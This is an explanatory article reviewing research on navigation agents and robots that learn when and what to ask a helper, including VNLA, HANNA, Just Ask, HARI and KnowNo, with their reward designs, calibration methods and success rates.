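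In one example, the agent has to find a towel in the kitchen. It sees two towels in a bathroom, ignores them and leaves, then gets lost and asks for help. The advisor replies, "turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left". The agent follows these directions, is still confused, and uses its last request. After following the second set of directions, it sees a towel in the kitchen and walks to it.

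Microsoft's *HELP! Training assistive indoor agents to ask for assistance via imitation learning*, an account of the project by the same researchers, explains why the agent needs a budget. Help only increases success, so an agent that could ask without limit or penalty would learn to ask at every step. The earlier cup examples dealt with this by subtracting a penalty for each question. A budget removes the need to set that penalty, but somebody still has to set the budget. The agent also gains nothing by saving a request on an easy errand.

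The budget B depends on the time limit T, the number of actions k that each answer describes, and the share τ of the time limit that help may cover:

B = τ · T / k

Nguyen and colleagues set τ to 0.4 and k to 4, and T is at most 25 steps. The largest budget is therefore 2.5 requests, which the program randomly rounds to two or three. Each answer covers four steps, so the advisor can direct the agent for about two fifths of its available time.

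### Five rules for when to ask

The agent has a navigation policy, which chooses movements, and a help policy, which decides whether to ask. At each step, the navigation policy first computes tentative probabilities for the six possible actions. The help policy receives these probabilities, which indicate how unsure the agent is, along with the camera image, the number of requests left and some of the navigation network's internal state. If it decides to ask, the program puts the advisor's directions in front of the original end-goal. The navigation policy then runs again with the help decision and any new directions as input and chooses the movement, so the agent can use an answer immediately.

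The help policy learns by imitating the help teacher. The ideal moments for asking depend on the agent's navigation skill, which changes during training, so finding them exactly would take a lot of computation. Nguyen and colleagues instead wrote five rules, and the teacher asks for help when any of them applies.

| The teacher asks when the agent | Does checking this require the map or the target? |
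|---|---|
| is more than 8 metres from the shortest path | Yes |
| is "confused", with tentative probabilities close to uniform | No |
| has stayed in the same place for nine steps | No |
| has at least as many requests left as steps | No |
| has reached a goal, but its most likely action is to move forward | Yes |

The second rule measures confusion by entropy. Six equally likely actions have the highest possible entropy, log 6, and the agent counts as confused if

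log 6 − H(p) < 1

where H(p) is the entropy of its tentative probabilities. If the agent gives turning left and turning right a probability of one half each, the difference is log 3, or about 1.1 with natural logarithms, so the agent doesn't count as confused. An even split over four actions gives about 0.4, which does count. The rule therefore detects an agent that has little idea what to do, but not one that is evenly divided between two doors.

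### Why the teacher moves the agent during a subgoal

The advisor's directions form a subgoal, a short task that brings the agent closer to the target. A program generates them by taking the next four actions on the shortest path, translating each into a fixed phrase and merging repeats. For example, two right turns become "turn 60 degrees right".

Learning to follow these directions is harder when the agent makes a mistake. If the advisor says to turn left and go forward but the agent turns right, the navigation teacher recalculates the best action from the new position, and that action may no longer match the advisor's words. Learning from these corrections might teach the agent to ignore the advisor, but following the original words from the wrong position could lead it into the wrong room.

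Nguyen and colleagues avoid the conflict by letting the navigation teacher move the agent for the four steps after each request. During those steps, the words always match the correct actions. The rest of the time, the agent follows its own choices and learns from the teacher what it should have done. But the agent never practises recovering from a misunderstood direction, which it may need to do in a real test.

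VNLA's simple directions kept this drawback small. When the advisor took control of the agent and carried out the directions itself, success in unseen buildings was 34.6%, compared with 34.5% when the agent had to carry them out. Success was 32.2% when the advisor took control without giving any directions in words, so the words gave the agent some useful information.

### Success with and without help

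The researchers compared five ways of spending the requests. The seen buildings had occurred in training, but with other errands.

| When the agent asks | Unseen buildings | Seen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.4% | 28.4% |
| At the start, until the budget runs out | 20.0% | 40.3% |
| At random steps | 25.1% | 43.0% |
| When the learned help policy decides to | 34.5% | 52.1% |
| When the help teacher decides to | 35.0% | 52.3% |

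All the agents that asked had the same budget, so the learned policy's lead of about nine points over random asking comes from better timing. The learned policy made over half its requests in the first fifth of the episode, but using the whole budget at once worked less well than asking at random times. The student also came within half a point of its teacher, so the teacher's rules were easy to imitate.

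VNLA is good evidence that the timing of requests for help matters, but weak evidence that an agent has to learn the timing. When the teacher used only the three rules that require no map or target, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of tasks in unseen buildings, slightly more than with all five rules. A program could apply those three rules directly. With only the other two rules, the agent's success rate was 8.8% at best. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the agent had memorised the training buildings and rarely strayed, so it saw few examples of being far from the path. *Just Ask* trained a similar decision with rewards instead of imitation.

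The simulator also gave every VNLA agent a hint. Moving forward normally takes the agent to the location nearest the centre of its view. But if the next location on the shortest path is within 30 degrees of the centre, the agent goes there instead. This keeps the teacher's instructions consistent, but it also steers the agent towards the goal whenever it is facing roughly the right way. All five policies benefit, so the comparison between them is still useful, but an agent in a real building would not get this hint.

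Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the agents recognised objects or just went to the right kind of room and stopped near one by luck. They omitted the room name, so that the end-goal became "Find a pillow". An agent trained with room names succeeded in 53.9% of these tasks in seen buildings and 41.6% in unseen ones. An agent trained without room names reached 53.7% and 44.8%, but only 43.7% and 33.4% when help was requested at random. The agents had therefore learned something about objects.

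Success in unseen buildings was higher than the original 34.5%, even though the instruction contained less information. The two sets of errands differ, but much of the rise probably comes from VNLA's scoring, which makes an errand easier when the instruction is vaguer. Without a room name, a pillow anywhere in the building counts as correct. The average errand had about 2.0 acceptable destinations, compared with 1.5 when the room was specified.

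### Helpers who know only part of the building

A real building rarely has an advisor who is always present and knows every route. *Help, Anna!* (Nguyen and Daumé, 2019) replaces this advisor with simulated helpers placed around the building. A helper notices the agent only when it comes within two metres, and knows only certain routes that start from the helper's location.

The agent receives an errand such as "find a mug", and the nearest mug is roughly 9 to 32 metres away. When the agent asks for help, the helper chooses, from the routes it knows, the one that passes closest to a mug. It replies with written directions and a picture of the place where the agent should leave the route. When the agent leaves the route, it receives a second picture, which shows the view from a place near a mug. The agent may still need to find another helper to reach a mug.

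The directions come from Room-to-Room, an earlier dataset of 21,567 route descriptions written by people, so they are much more varied than VNLA's fixed phrases. HANNA also has no fixed budget of requests, but the agent can ask only near a helper, and the help teacher discourages it from asking twice in the same place.

HANNA's buildings have an average of 125 connected locations, so having people write directions between every pair would be expensive, requiring 15,500 sets per building. Nguyen and Daumé proved that far fewer are enough if the locations are arranged as a tree. People write directions from each location to the places 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps closer to the root, and back again. The agent can then travel between any two locations by going up the tree and down another branch. For 125 locations, this takes at most about 1,740 sets of directions. The proof assumes that the agent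 follows every set correctly. HANNA used existing routes instead, about 211 per building.

### Predicting whether the agent will make progress

HANNA's help teacher uses three conditions:

- The agent is lost, meaning that it will not get any closer to the target than it is now.
- The agent is uncertain and its most likely movement is wrong.
- The agent has not already asked for help at this location.

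The teacher recommends asking for help when the third condition and at least one of the first two hold. Whether the agent is lost depends on what it does later, so the teacher labels every step after the training episode ends. For example, if the agent was four metres from a mug at step ten and never got closer, the teacher marks it as lost at step ten.

During a test, the agent can't see its future, so it has to predict whether it will make progress. Nguyen and Daumé trained it to predict each of the three conditions as well as the decision to ask. In their original evaluation in unseen buildings, the agent was right 76.9% of the time when it predicted that it was lost, and 86.6% when it predicted that it was uncertain and wrong. However, it recognised fewer than half of the cases where each condition applied, so it often failed to notice that it needed help but seldom asked without a reason.

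Learning to predict the conditions mainly reduced unnecessary requests. On validation errands in unseen buildings, agents with and without this training succeeded about equally often (45.4% and 45.7%), but the trained agent made 4.5 requests per errand instead of 8.1. In seen buildings, the training also raised success from 69.5% to 86.1%.

### Learning not to repeat mistakes

Repeating the same choice can also make an agent walk in circles. Suppose it enters the bathroom from the hallway while looking for a mug, returns to the hallway and enters the bathroom again. Ordinary imitation training penalises it for giving too little probability to the correct movement. HANNA also penalises it for giving probability to wrong movements it has already made at that location under the same instruction:

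loss = −log p(correct movement) + α · average of log p(earlier mistakes)

The constant α sets the weight of the second part. Lowering the probability of going back into the bathroom lowers the loss. Nguyen and Daumé call this training "curiosity-encouraging" because it pushes the agent to try something new.

No teacher identifies the agent's mistakes during a test, so the agent has to learn a general habit of varying its choices. Its network finds earlier moments in the episode that closely resemble the current one and subtracts a weighted version of them from its internal state. The agent can then make a different decision when it visits the same hallway a second time.

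In unseen buildings, the extra penalty reduced the share of steps on which the agent repeated a navigation mistake from 25.2% to 20.5%, and the share of help requests made at places it had already visited on the same task from 39.9% to 10.8%. Success rose from 41.9% to 45.4%. On validation errands in seen buildings, which the agent can remember and so has less need to try something new, success was about the same with the penalty (86.1%) as without it (86.7%), and the agent made more requests (2.7 instead of 2.0).

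### When asking matters and when understanding matters more

The main results in *Help, Anna!* are 88.4% success in seen buildings and 47.5% in unseen ones, but these figures partly depended on which errands the program ran together. When one agent in a group switched tasks and reset part of its memory, the program also reset the others, which sometimes helped them escape a loop. In Appendix G, Nguyen and Daumé give results from running each errand separately, which makes the agent's behaviour deterministic. They recommend using those results for comparisons, and the table does so.

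| Agent | Success, seen | Requests per errand, seen | Success, unseen | Requests per errand, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 17.2% | 0 | 8.1% | 0 |
| Asks at random | 78.4% | 4.1 | 36.0% | 6.6 |
| Asks after every five steps | 86.6% | 3.5 | 33.6% | 7.1 |
| Learned help policy | 86.7% | 2.7 | 45.4% | 4.4 |
| Learned help policy, with directions followed perfectly | 90.2% | 2.4 | 79.0% | 3.0 |

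In seen buildings, the learned policy succeeded no more often than a fixed rule of asking every five steps, although it made fewer requests. In unseen buildings, it beat random asking by more than nine points and also made fewer requests. The timing of its requests may not account for the whole lead, because training the other agents failed with the full penalty for repeated mistakes, and the researchers had to halve the penalty for them.

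Following the directions well mattered more than asking for them at better moments. When HANNA's navigation teacher carried out each set of directions, success in unseen buildings rose from 45.4% to 79.0%, more than three times the gain from better-timed requests. A similar change in VNLA made almost no difference, because its advisor used only a few phrases. HANNA's agent often asked a helper who knew a useful route and then failed to follow it. The written directions still helped, since the agent succeeded in only 29.9% of errands in unseen buildings when it had just the helper's picture.

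### Agents that come to depend on the helper

VNLA's researchers tested each agent only with the help policy it had trained with, so they didn't find out how an agent that expects help performs without it. *Good Time to Ask* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) tested this in simulated kitchens. Its agent, which learned from rewards, could ask whether the target was in view and receive an image marking its location. An agent trained with constant access to this help found the target in 70.9% of episodes in familiar kitchens when the helper was available and 4.8% when it wasn't. An agent that had never had help succeeded in 35.2%.

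Making the helper available in only a quarter of the training episodes largely solved this problem. That agent succeeded in 51.6% of episodes with the helper and 40.6% without. It depended less on help, but also made less use of it when it was available.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, study agents that have no contact with an expert during training and must decide afterwards when to call on it. VNLA and HANNA could not train this way, because both need a simulated helper throughout training and teachers that know the map and the target.

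### Lost, but never in doubt about which cup

Microsoft's account opens with a person in bed who asks a robot to check whether the back door is open. The robot asks, "Which door?" A VNLA agent could not ask this clarification question. It can only signal for help, and the advisor always responds with help with the route.

The errands also give the agent no reason to ask which object the speaker means. "Find a pillow in one of the bedrooms" is underspecified because it omits the route, but its target is not ambiguous, because any pillow in any bedroom will do. HANNA likewise accepts any mug when the errand is to find one. An agent that always stops at the first of four cups it finds would have a success rate of 100% under VNLA's or HANNA's criteria, but only 25% if the speaker wanted one particular cup that was equally likely to be any of the four.

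The rules for asking have the same limitation. An agent about to stop beside a cup isn't far from the path, confused about its next movement or failing to make progress, so under these rules it has no reason to ask, even if there are three more cups in the next room. VNLA and HANNA therefore teach agents to notice when they are lost, but not when the speaker's intent is unclear.

Counting only the intended object as a success would not fix this on its own. *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information from Humans* (Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé, 2021) made that change in a system called HARI. The simulated person chooses one location in advance, and the agent fails if it goes anywhere else, even to another object that matches the request. The agent can ask for a fuller description of the goal, a description of where it is now, or a subgoal on the way.

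In unseen buildings, the agent succeeded in 3.0% of errands without help, 9.7% when it began by asking about the goal, and 19.8% with a learned mixture of all three requests. When the researchers let the agent carry out every subgoal perfectly, success rose to 92.6%. The agent then stopped asking about the goal and instead asked for an average of 6.3 subgoals per errand. The assistant knew which location the person had in mind, so its directions led there without the agent finding out which object the person wanted.

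This only works if the helper knows both the route and the target. Microsoft expects the requester to be the helper in most real cases, but the requester may not know the route. A stranger in the corridor might give good directions to the kitchen without knowing which cup the requester wants.

More recent agents can ask several kinds of question. *Ask to Evolve* (2026) describes one that can request clarification, guidance or help with an obstacle. *SAIN* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on instructions such as "Search for the chair", where only one chair in the building is correct. The agent can ask what the chair looks like, which way to go and whether a chair it has found is the right one. Although the oracle that answers knows the whole building and the agent uses large pretrained models, the agent succeeded in only 25.4% of episodes. The best earlier agent that could ask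 questions reached 20.2%. The task is difficult partly because the agent must stop within 25 centimetres of a suitable viewing position, whereas VNLA and HANNA allow two metres.

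## Learning from reward when to ask and what to ask

An agent that learns from reward receives a penalty for each question and learns by trial and error whether the answer helps enough to justify the penalty. It therefore doesn't need a help teacher like VNLA's to mark the right moments for asking. *Just Ask* tried this approach with written route instructions and compared it with a simple rule that a programmer can add to an already trained agent.

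The instructions come from Room-to-Room, the dataset that also supplied HANNA's directions. At each point in a scanned building, the agent sees the full panorama and either walks to a neighbouring point or stops. It succeeds if it stops within three metres of the end of the route described in the instruction. In the two-door example, the described route ends just before a bed, but both doors lead to bedrooms.

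### A threshold and a trained question

The simpler agent asks when it has no clear favourite among its next moves. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of its two most likely actions, it asks whenever

p₁ − p₂ < ε

With the threshold ε at 0.5, an agent that assigns probability 0.5 to the left door and 0.4 to the right door asks for help, while one that assigns them 0.8 and 0.1 continues without asking. The researchers applied this rule only during testing, so the agent never practised asking during training.

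The second agent has "ask" as an action alongside its moves. Asking carries a fixed penalty and leaves the agent where it is. The researchers trained it with imitation learning and actor-critic learning. In actor-critic learning, one part of the network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much reward will follow. An action that turns out better than the critic's estimate becomes more likely.

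The agent earns +2 for finishing in the right place and −2 otherwise. Because that reward comes late, the researchers added two terms at every step. If x is the agent's position, x′ its next position, g the goal, d the walking distance and r(x) the point on the described route nearest to x, the terms are

progress = d(x, g) − d(x′, g)

deviation = −d(x′, r(x))

The agent receives their sum, minus the penalty if it asked.

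The researchers report that without the deviation term the agent asked at every step, though they give no figures for that version. They explain that an agent that keeps to the route meets fewer ambiguities. The progress term can't keep it there, because total progress over a journey equals the starting distance from the goal minus the final distance. Every path that reaches the goal therefore earns the same progress reward, even one that cuts through the wrong room. But the instruction describes what a walker sees along the route, so once the agent has left it, "turn left at the piano" may match nothing in view. The agent then has to guess at every later move, which makes the oracle's answer worth the penalty each time.

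The penalty for asking is also small relative to the other rewards. Suppose the right move brings the agent two metres closer to the goal and the wrong one takes it two metres further away. For an agent on the route, the reward for the right move is 4 higher than for the wrong one, with or without the deviation term. At a penalty of 0.1, asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a wrong move exceeds 2.5%. The deviation term reduces questions by keeping the agent where the instruction still matches what it sees and its own choices are usually right, not by making a question at a junction less worthwhile.

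### What the questions bought

| Agent | Success, unseen | Questions, unseen | Success, seen | Questions, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 47.1% | 0 | 55.1% | 0 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 56.2% | 0.56 | 61.4% | 0.58 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 69.5% | 1.33 | 75.9% | 1.34 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 80.7% | 1.99 | 85.4% | 1.95 |
| Trained, penalty 0.1 | 73.2% | 1.92 | 79.0% | 1.25 |
| Trained, penalty 0.3 | 67.6% | 1.41 | 70.4% | 0.74 |
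| Trained, penalty 0.5 | 49.4% | 0.15 | 59.0% | 0.06 |

In familiar buildings, the trained agent reached 79.0% success with an average of 1.25 questions, while the threshold agent reached 75.9% with 1.34. In unseen buildings, the threshold agent did better for a similar number of questions. The trained agent did adjust to the unseen buildings, asking about 50% more questions there. The threshold agent asked equally often in both kinds of building, so its confidence had barely fallen in the unseen ones, even though its success rate without questions was eight points lower there.

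At a threshold of 0.5, the agent made 4.92 moves per route, and the oracle supplied about two in five. The oracle has access to the agent's position and replies with the next move on the shortest path to the goal. Because the oracle helps with the route, the rise from 47.1% to 80.7% doesn't show that the agent could recognise ambiguity. The researchers left narrower questions, such as "Shall I turn left or right?", for later work.

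The answers also served as training data. The researchers had the trained agent follow 1,500 instructions in unseen buildings, asking questions along the way, and trained it further on the corrected routes. They then tested it on different routes in the same buildings without letting it ask questions, and it succeeded in 55.4% of them. An earlier method, in which the agent practises on routes with machine-written instructions, reached 50.4% with the same amount of data.

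### When the helper is wrong

People sometimes give wrong directions. The researchers simulated this by replacing some of the oracle's answers with other available moves, usually ones close in angle to the correct one.

| Wrong answers | Threshold agent (0.5): success | Questions | Trained agent (0.1): success | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.7% | 1.99 | 73.2% | 1.92 |
| 10% | 74.3% | 1.99 | 73.1% | 2.25 |
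| 20% | 68.8% | 1.99 | 73.1% | 2.69 |
| 30% | 61.9% | 1.99 | 73.2% | 3.55 |
| 40% | 56.2% | 1.94 | 72.2% | 4.44 |

As the error rate rose, the threshold agent kept asking about two questions per route and its success rate fell steadily, though even with 40% of answers wrong it did better than with no answers. The trained agent maintained its success rate by asking more questions. At the highest error rate it received about 2.7 correct answers per route, compared with 1.9 when every answer was correct, presumably because it needed some of the correct answers to recover from the wrong ones.

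This is the best argument in *Just Ask* for training the decision, but it depends on how the errors arise. The simulated helper errs at random, so the next answer will probably be right. A person who has misunderstood which bedroom the robot is in will repeat the mistake when asked again. The low penalty also favors repeated questions. Asking 4.44 questions reduces the agent's reward by 0.44 in total, while the difference between success and failure is 4. A person might find it easier to fetch the wallet than to answer four or five questions during a short walk.

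### Choosing what to ask for

The trained agent in *Just Ask* can only ask what to do next. In HARI, Nguyen and colleagues let the agent choose among three kinds of request. An agent looking for a rice cooker can ask about its own location ("in the living room, next to a couch"), for more information about the goal ("in the kitchen, next to a sink") or for a subgoal ("find the statue in the hallway").

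A description of the agent's surroundings makes up for poor perception. A description of the goal is the closest of the three to clarifying the instruction, and a subgoal helps the agent with its route.

The agent keeps its tasks in a stack. A new subgoal goes on top of the main goal. The agent pursues the top task until it judges that task complete, then removes it. The assistant places each subgoal about halfway to the current goal and at most three points away. If the stack has room for three tasks, the agent can ask for a subgoal of a subgoal.

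The agent first learned to navigate by imitating shortest paths, using detailed descriptions of the rooms and objects around it. The researchers then froze this navigation policy and removed from its input the name of the current room and all but the 100 most common of about 1,000 object types, to simulate the poorer perception of a robot in a real home. They used actor-critic training to teach a second policy whether to move, finish or make one of the three requests. The second policy received the navigation policy's action probabilities and internal state, so it could learn which request to make for each kind of problem.

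The agent loses 0.01 reward for each move or request. When it stops, it loses 1 for each move still needed to reach the goal, so stopping one move away carries the same penalty as 100 requests. The reward also includes the change in remaining distance at every step. These changes add up to a constant over an episode, so they don't affect which policy is best. The deviation term in *Just Ask* depends on the agent's path, so it may change the best policy.

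The researchers tested the agent from new starting rooms in familiar buildings, with new kinds of object in familiar buildings, and in unseen buildings.

| Requests | New starting room | New kind of object | Unseen building |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 16.4% | 3.0% |
| Goal, once | 67.2% | 56.6% | 9.7% |
| Current location, at every step | 77.9% | 30.6% | 4.1% |
| Both of these | 97.8% | 81.7% | 9.4% |
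| As many of each kind as the trained policy, but largely at random moments | 78.8% | 68.5% | 12.7% |
| Trained policy | 85.8% | 78.2% | 19.8% |

The agent mostly needs to know where it is if the object is familiar, and more about the goal if the object is new. In an unseen building, neither description raises its success rate above 10%, and only subgoals help much. The trained policy learned this pattern. It asked about the goal once, at the first step, and made most of its subgoal requests in the middle of the task, after its own attempt had failed. It requested about 3.5 times as many subgoals in unseen buildings as for new objects. Choosing when to ask gave it a lead of seven to ten points over badly timed requests.

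The trained policy still seems to have asked too little when it started from a new room, even by the experiment's own penalties. Asking for both descriptions throughout takes about twelve requests, for a total penalty of 0.12. The trained policy failed 12 percentage points more often than asking for both did, which adds an average penalty of at least 0.12 per errand before counting its own requests. Letting the stack hold more subgoals had mixed effects. On validation errands in unseen buildings, success rose from 12.5% without subgoals to 21.6% with room for one and 33.5% with room for two. From new starting rooms, it fell from 92.2% to 86.9% and then 83.2%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the critic overestimates the value of requesting subgoals, so the agent requests more than it needs.

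They also trained a policy with an assistant that ignored which kind of information the agent requested and gave one of the three kinds at random. Success fell by only four to seven points. The replies were still true, so this is a milder fault than pointing to the wrong door. HARI's replies are lists of features instead of sentences, so it doesn't test whether an agent could understand what a person told it.

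### Unsure of the words or unsure of the move

The threshold agent treats a close call between two moves as a reason to ask. But a close call can have more than one cause. If m is a possible reading of the instruction, the probability of a move a is

P(a) = Σₘ P(m) · P(a | m)

Imagine two agents that each give the left and right doors a probability of one half. One knows exactly what to do under each reading but can't tell which reading is right. The other understands the instruction but can't recognise the doorway in its camera image. Their probabilities are the same, so a threshold treats them alike. The entropy of the next move has two parts:

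H(a) = I(a; m) + H(a | m)

I(a; m) is the uncertainty about the action a that knowing the right reading m would remove, and H(a | m) is the uncertainty that would remain. The agent that can't choose between readings has its whole bit of uncertainty in I(a; m), while the agent that can't see the doorway has it all in H(a | m). H(a | m) can also be large because two moves would do equally well. A clarification question helps only with I(a; m). Being told the next move removes both kinds of uncertainty, which is why *Just Ask* could succeed without separating them.

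Naszádi, Manggala and Monz (2023), in *Aligning Predictive Uncertainty with Clarification Questions in Grounded Dialog*, tested whether an agent's low confidence can be used to detect unclear instructions. In their first, toy experiment, an agent sees two objects and receives one word meant to identify one of them. After training only on clear words, it is given "yellow" when both objects are yellow. Ideally, it would give each object a probability of one half, for an average loss of 0.69. A single network often gave one object most of the probability, and its average loss was 1.71. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks reduced the loss to 0.71, almost the ideal.

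The harder test used recorded conversations in which one person tells another how to build a structure from coloured blocks. The researchers trained an agent on the instructions that the human builder had carried out, then checked whether it was less certain about those that had made the builder ask a question. They scored each measure of uncertainty by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen unclear instruction as more uncertain than a randomly chosen clear one, where 0.5 is chance. The measure they took from *Just Ask*, the gap between the two best answers, scored between 0.51 and 0.59, which didn't differ significantly from chance. The best of the other measures reached 0.65.

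The agent's uncertainty did respond to ambiguity when nothing else changed. Naszádi and colleagues edited clear instructions by deleting the colour, deleting the number of blocks, or changing the colour of a block the instruction mentioned. Deleting the colour raised the averaged model's uncertainty in 92% of pairs of original and edited instructions, and deleting the number did so in 79%. But some clear instructions left the agent more uncertain than some unclear ones, so no single threshold could separate them. This was mainly because uncertainty rose as the conversation and the structure grew, even over a range in which the agent's accuracy stayed constant. With a fixed threshold, the agent would therefore ask more questions late in a conversation, however clear the instructions were.

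These small models built poorly, scoring about 0.35 out of 1 for how well their blocks matched the human builder's. When an agent is unsure how to build anything, its uncertainty is a poor sign that an instruction is unclear. More capable language models have the opposite problem. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 measures of uncertainty on five models, including GPT-4.1, using 539 factual questions written in three versions: one with a single answer, one that accepted any of several answers, and one with so much context removed that nobody could answer it without clarification.

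Questions with several acceptable answers raised the uncertainty scores, because the models spread their probability over those answers. Questions that needed clarification produced lower scores than questions the models simply got wrong. The models picked one reading, answered it consistently, and almost never produced a clarifying question. In the cup errand, an agent like this would hesitate over "bring me any cup", when all four would do, and confidently fetch one for "bring the cup". The experiment covers question answering and excludes models that reason at length before replying, so it doesn't show how current agents behave. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also cites a proof that two common families of uncertainty measures are guaranteed to track a model's lack of knowledge only when the input contains no ambiguity.

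### Calibrating the decision to ask

A threshold such as 0.5 has no fixed meaning, because one model may give 0.5 where another gives 0.9. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) instead set the threshold from data. Their system, KnowNo, gives a language model a description of the scene and an instruction. For example, the instruction might be "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each of the five options a probability.

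Conformal prediction, a statistical method, then decides how many options remain open:

1. The researchers collect 400 example scenarios in which they know the right option.
2. For each, they compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that option.
3. For a target of 85%, they sort the scores and take the 341st smallest, q.
4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
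5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

If the new scenario resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of 401 places in the ranking. It has a 341/401 chance, or just over 85%, of falling in the first 341, so the robot keeps the right option at least that often. In practice, the researchers use a slightly stricter threshold to reuse the same 400 examples. Suppose q is 0.8. If the robot gives four cups probabilities of 0.45, 0.35, 0.1 and 0.1, it keeps the first two and asks which of them the person wants. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it brings the first cup without asking.

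On a real robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. A simpler method, which adds options to the set until their probabilities reach a fixed total, needed help in 81% of trials to achieve the same success rate. Without help, the robot chose correctly in 62% of trials. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) kept the guarantee and further reduced unnecessary questions by having the language model reflect on its own uncertainty while planning.

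A person's answer to KnowNo clarifies the instruction, because the person chooses among readings that the robot offers. But calibration controls how often the robot succeeds, not why it asks. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the system still chose correctly in 87% of trials but needed help in 86% of them. The instructions were no less clear than before, so the person was making up for a weaker model.

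The guarantee also depends on assumptions that are harder to meet in an unfamiliar home. The new requests must come from the same source as the examples, the person must answer correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the action it chooses. In the kitchen, the robot planned 87% of tasks correctly but completed only 76%. The guaranteed success rate is also an average over all requests, so if half of them are ambiguous, a robot could meet an 85% target by succeeding on 99% of the clear requests and 71% of the ambiguous ones.

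*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that reliable confidence at each step doesn't give reliable confidence in the whole task. An agent that is right at 90% of steps completes ten steps in a row 35% of the time if its errors are independent, and up to 90% of the time if they all fall in the same few episodes. In the paper's experiments, with four models and up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

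Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, applied calibration to the route instructions of *Just Ask*. They first calibrated each step separately, with a target of keeping the right move in the agent's set of possible moves 70% of the time. In unseen buildings, the sets of an agent called DUET included the right move at only 60.8% of steps. They contained 1.0 moves on average, so DUET would almost never have asked for help. Ren and colleagues had already handled dependent steps by scoring a whole plan by its least confident step. *ENCP* extended this to routes of any length, using each route's worst step and adjusting for the policy's confidence. DUET's sets then included the right move at 89.7% of steps, but they averaged 5.2 moves. One hard step can determine the score for a whole route, and a person shown five possible directions may be unsure what the robot has understood.

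The method is meant to guarantee that the right move stays in the set along the entire route. This held almost exactly when calibration and test routes came from the same pool. When the researchers calibrated in familiar buildings and tested in unseen ones, as would happen with a robot delivered to a new home, coverage of whole routes fell short of the target in five of six combinations of agent and dataset.

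The size of the set still worked well as a trigger for asking. DUET succeeded on 71.2% of routes without help and on 91.1% when it asked for help whenever the set had more than eight moves, which happened at about a third of its steps. The helper was again an oracle that always gave the correct next move. The researchers also tried the size limits on the test routes themselves, so 91.1% is probably optimistic.

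### Telling an unclear request from a missing skill

A system can calibrate a judgement of whether the instruction is ambiguous, instead of the robot's confidence in its next action. *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (2025) does this with several language models that rate how ambiguous a request is. Its calibration set has only 40 requests, which people labelled as ambiguous or not. The system asks for clarification when it classifies a request as ambiguous or can't classify it either way.

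*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) gives a robot arm a different response to each kind of uncertainty. The robot generates ten possible sequences of movements and predicts the outcome of each. A model that handles images and text describes the outcomes in words and compares them with the instruction. It can also choose "none of the above". After calibration, the robot acts if a single outcome remains and asks a question if several remain. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take control of the arm and show it what to do, then learns from the demonstration.

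If the instruction is "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten sequences put the block in the right-hand hole, the model tends to approve them, although the speaker may be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model list the possible intentions, estimate how likely each one is, and judge the outcomes separately under each. This is the sum over readings from the two-door example, with the terms written out. A left-handed speaker would want the left-hand hole, which none of the sequences uses, so "none of the above" now receives some of the probability.

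Yuan and colleagues also require the set to contain every option that fits the words of the instruction, which pushes the robot to ask even when it has a good guess. In KnowNo's basic form, the set only has to contain the option the person had in mind, so a robot that guesses preferences well has little reason to ask.

When the arm had to put a cup in one of two bins, checking outcomes without calibration raised success by 45 points on clear instructions but only 15 on ambiguous ones. Calibration and questions added 15 more points on the ambiguous ones. The person intervened during 6% of the robot's steps, counting each question as one step. A method that requests help whenever several copies of the policy disagree about the next movement needed intervention during 16% of steps. Copies can disagree about how to grip a cup even when every grip would work, so their disagreement is a poor sign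 that the robot needs help.

Each task had only 40 test trials. Also, when the set contains one outcome together with "none of the above", the rules have the robot ask the person what they meant, even if the instruction was clear and the robot only doubts that it can do the job.

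## Exploring instead of asking when a route description is vague

When a route description is vague, a robot can often fill the gap by walking a few steps and looking, which doesn't require anyone to answer a question. *Active Visual Information Gathering for Vision-Language Navigation* gives the example of an agent that starts in a bathroom with two doors and is told to leave and walk along the pool. Only one door matches the instruction. If the agent has to choose immediately, it may pick the wrong one, but it can find the pool by looking through both doors first.

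The agent follows Room-to-Room instructions and has the same success criterion as the *Just Ask* agent, but it explores briefly where that agent would ask a question.

### From a look to a decision

At each point, the agent has several directions it could walk in. A neural network summarises the instruction and the journey so far, and the agent gives each direction a probability based on how well the view that way fits the summary. Exploration enriches the view. If v is the list of numbers that describes a direction, f is what the agent found there and W is a learned set of weights, the agent replaces v with

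v + W · f

and recalculates the probabilities by the same rule. With the instruction "Travel to the end of the hallway", the agent at first gave a wrong direction a probability of 0.6. After exploring, it raised the score of the correct direction and reached the goal.

A second policy decides when and where to look:

1. It scores every direction the agent could explore, along with the option to stop exploring.
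2. If a direction scores highest, the agent goes one step that way and stores the parts of the new view that seem relevant to the instruction.
3. The agent then goes further or ends the excursion. The main version allows up to four steps.
4. The agent adds what it found to its description of that direction, crosses the direction off the list and returns to step 1.
5. Once stopping scores highest, or no directions are left, the agent chooses its next move along the route.

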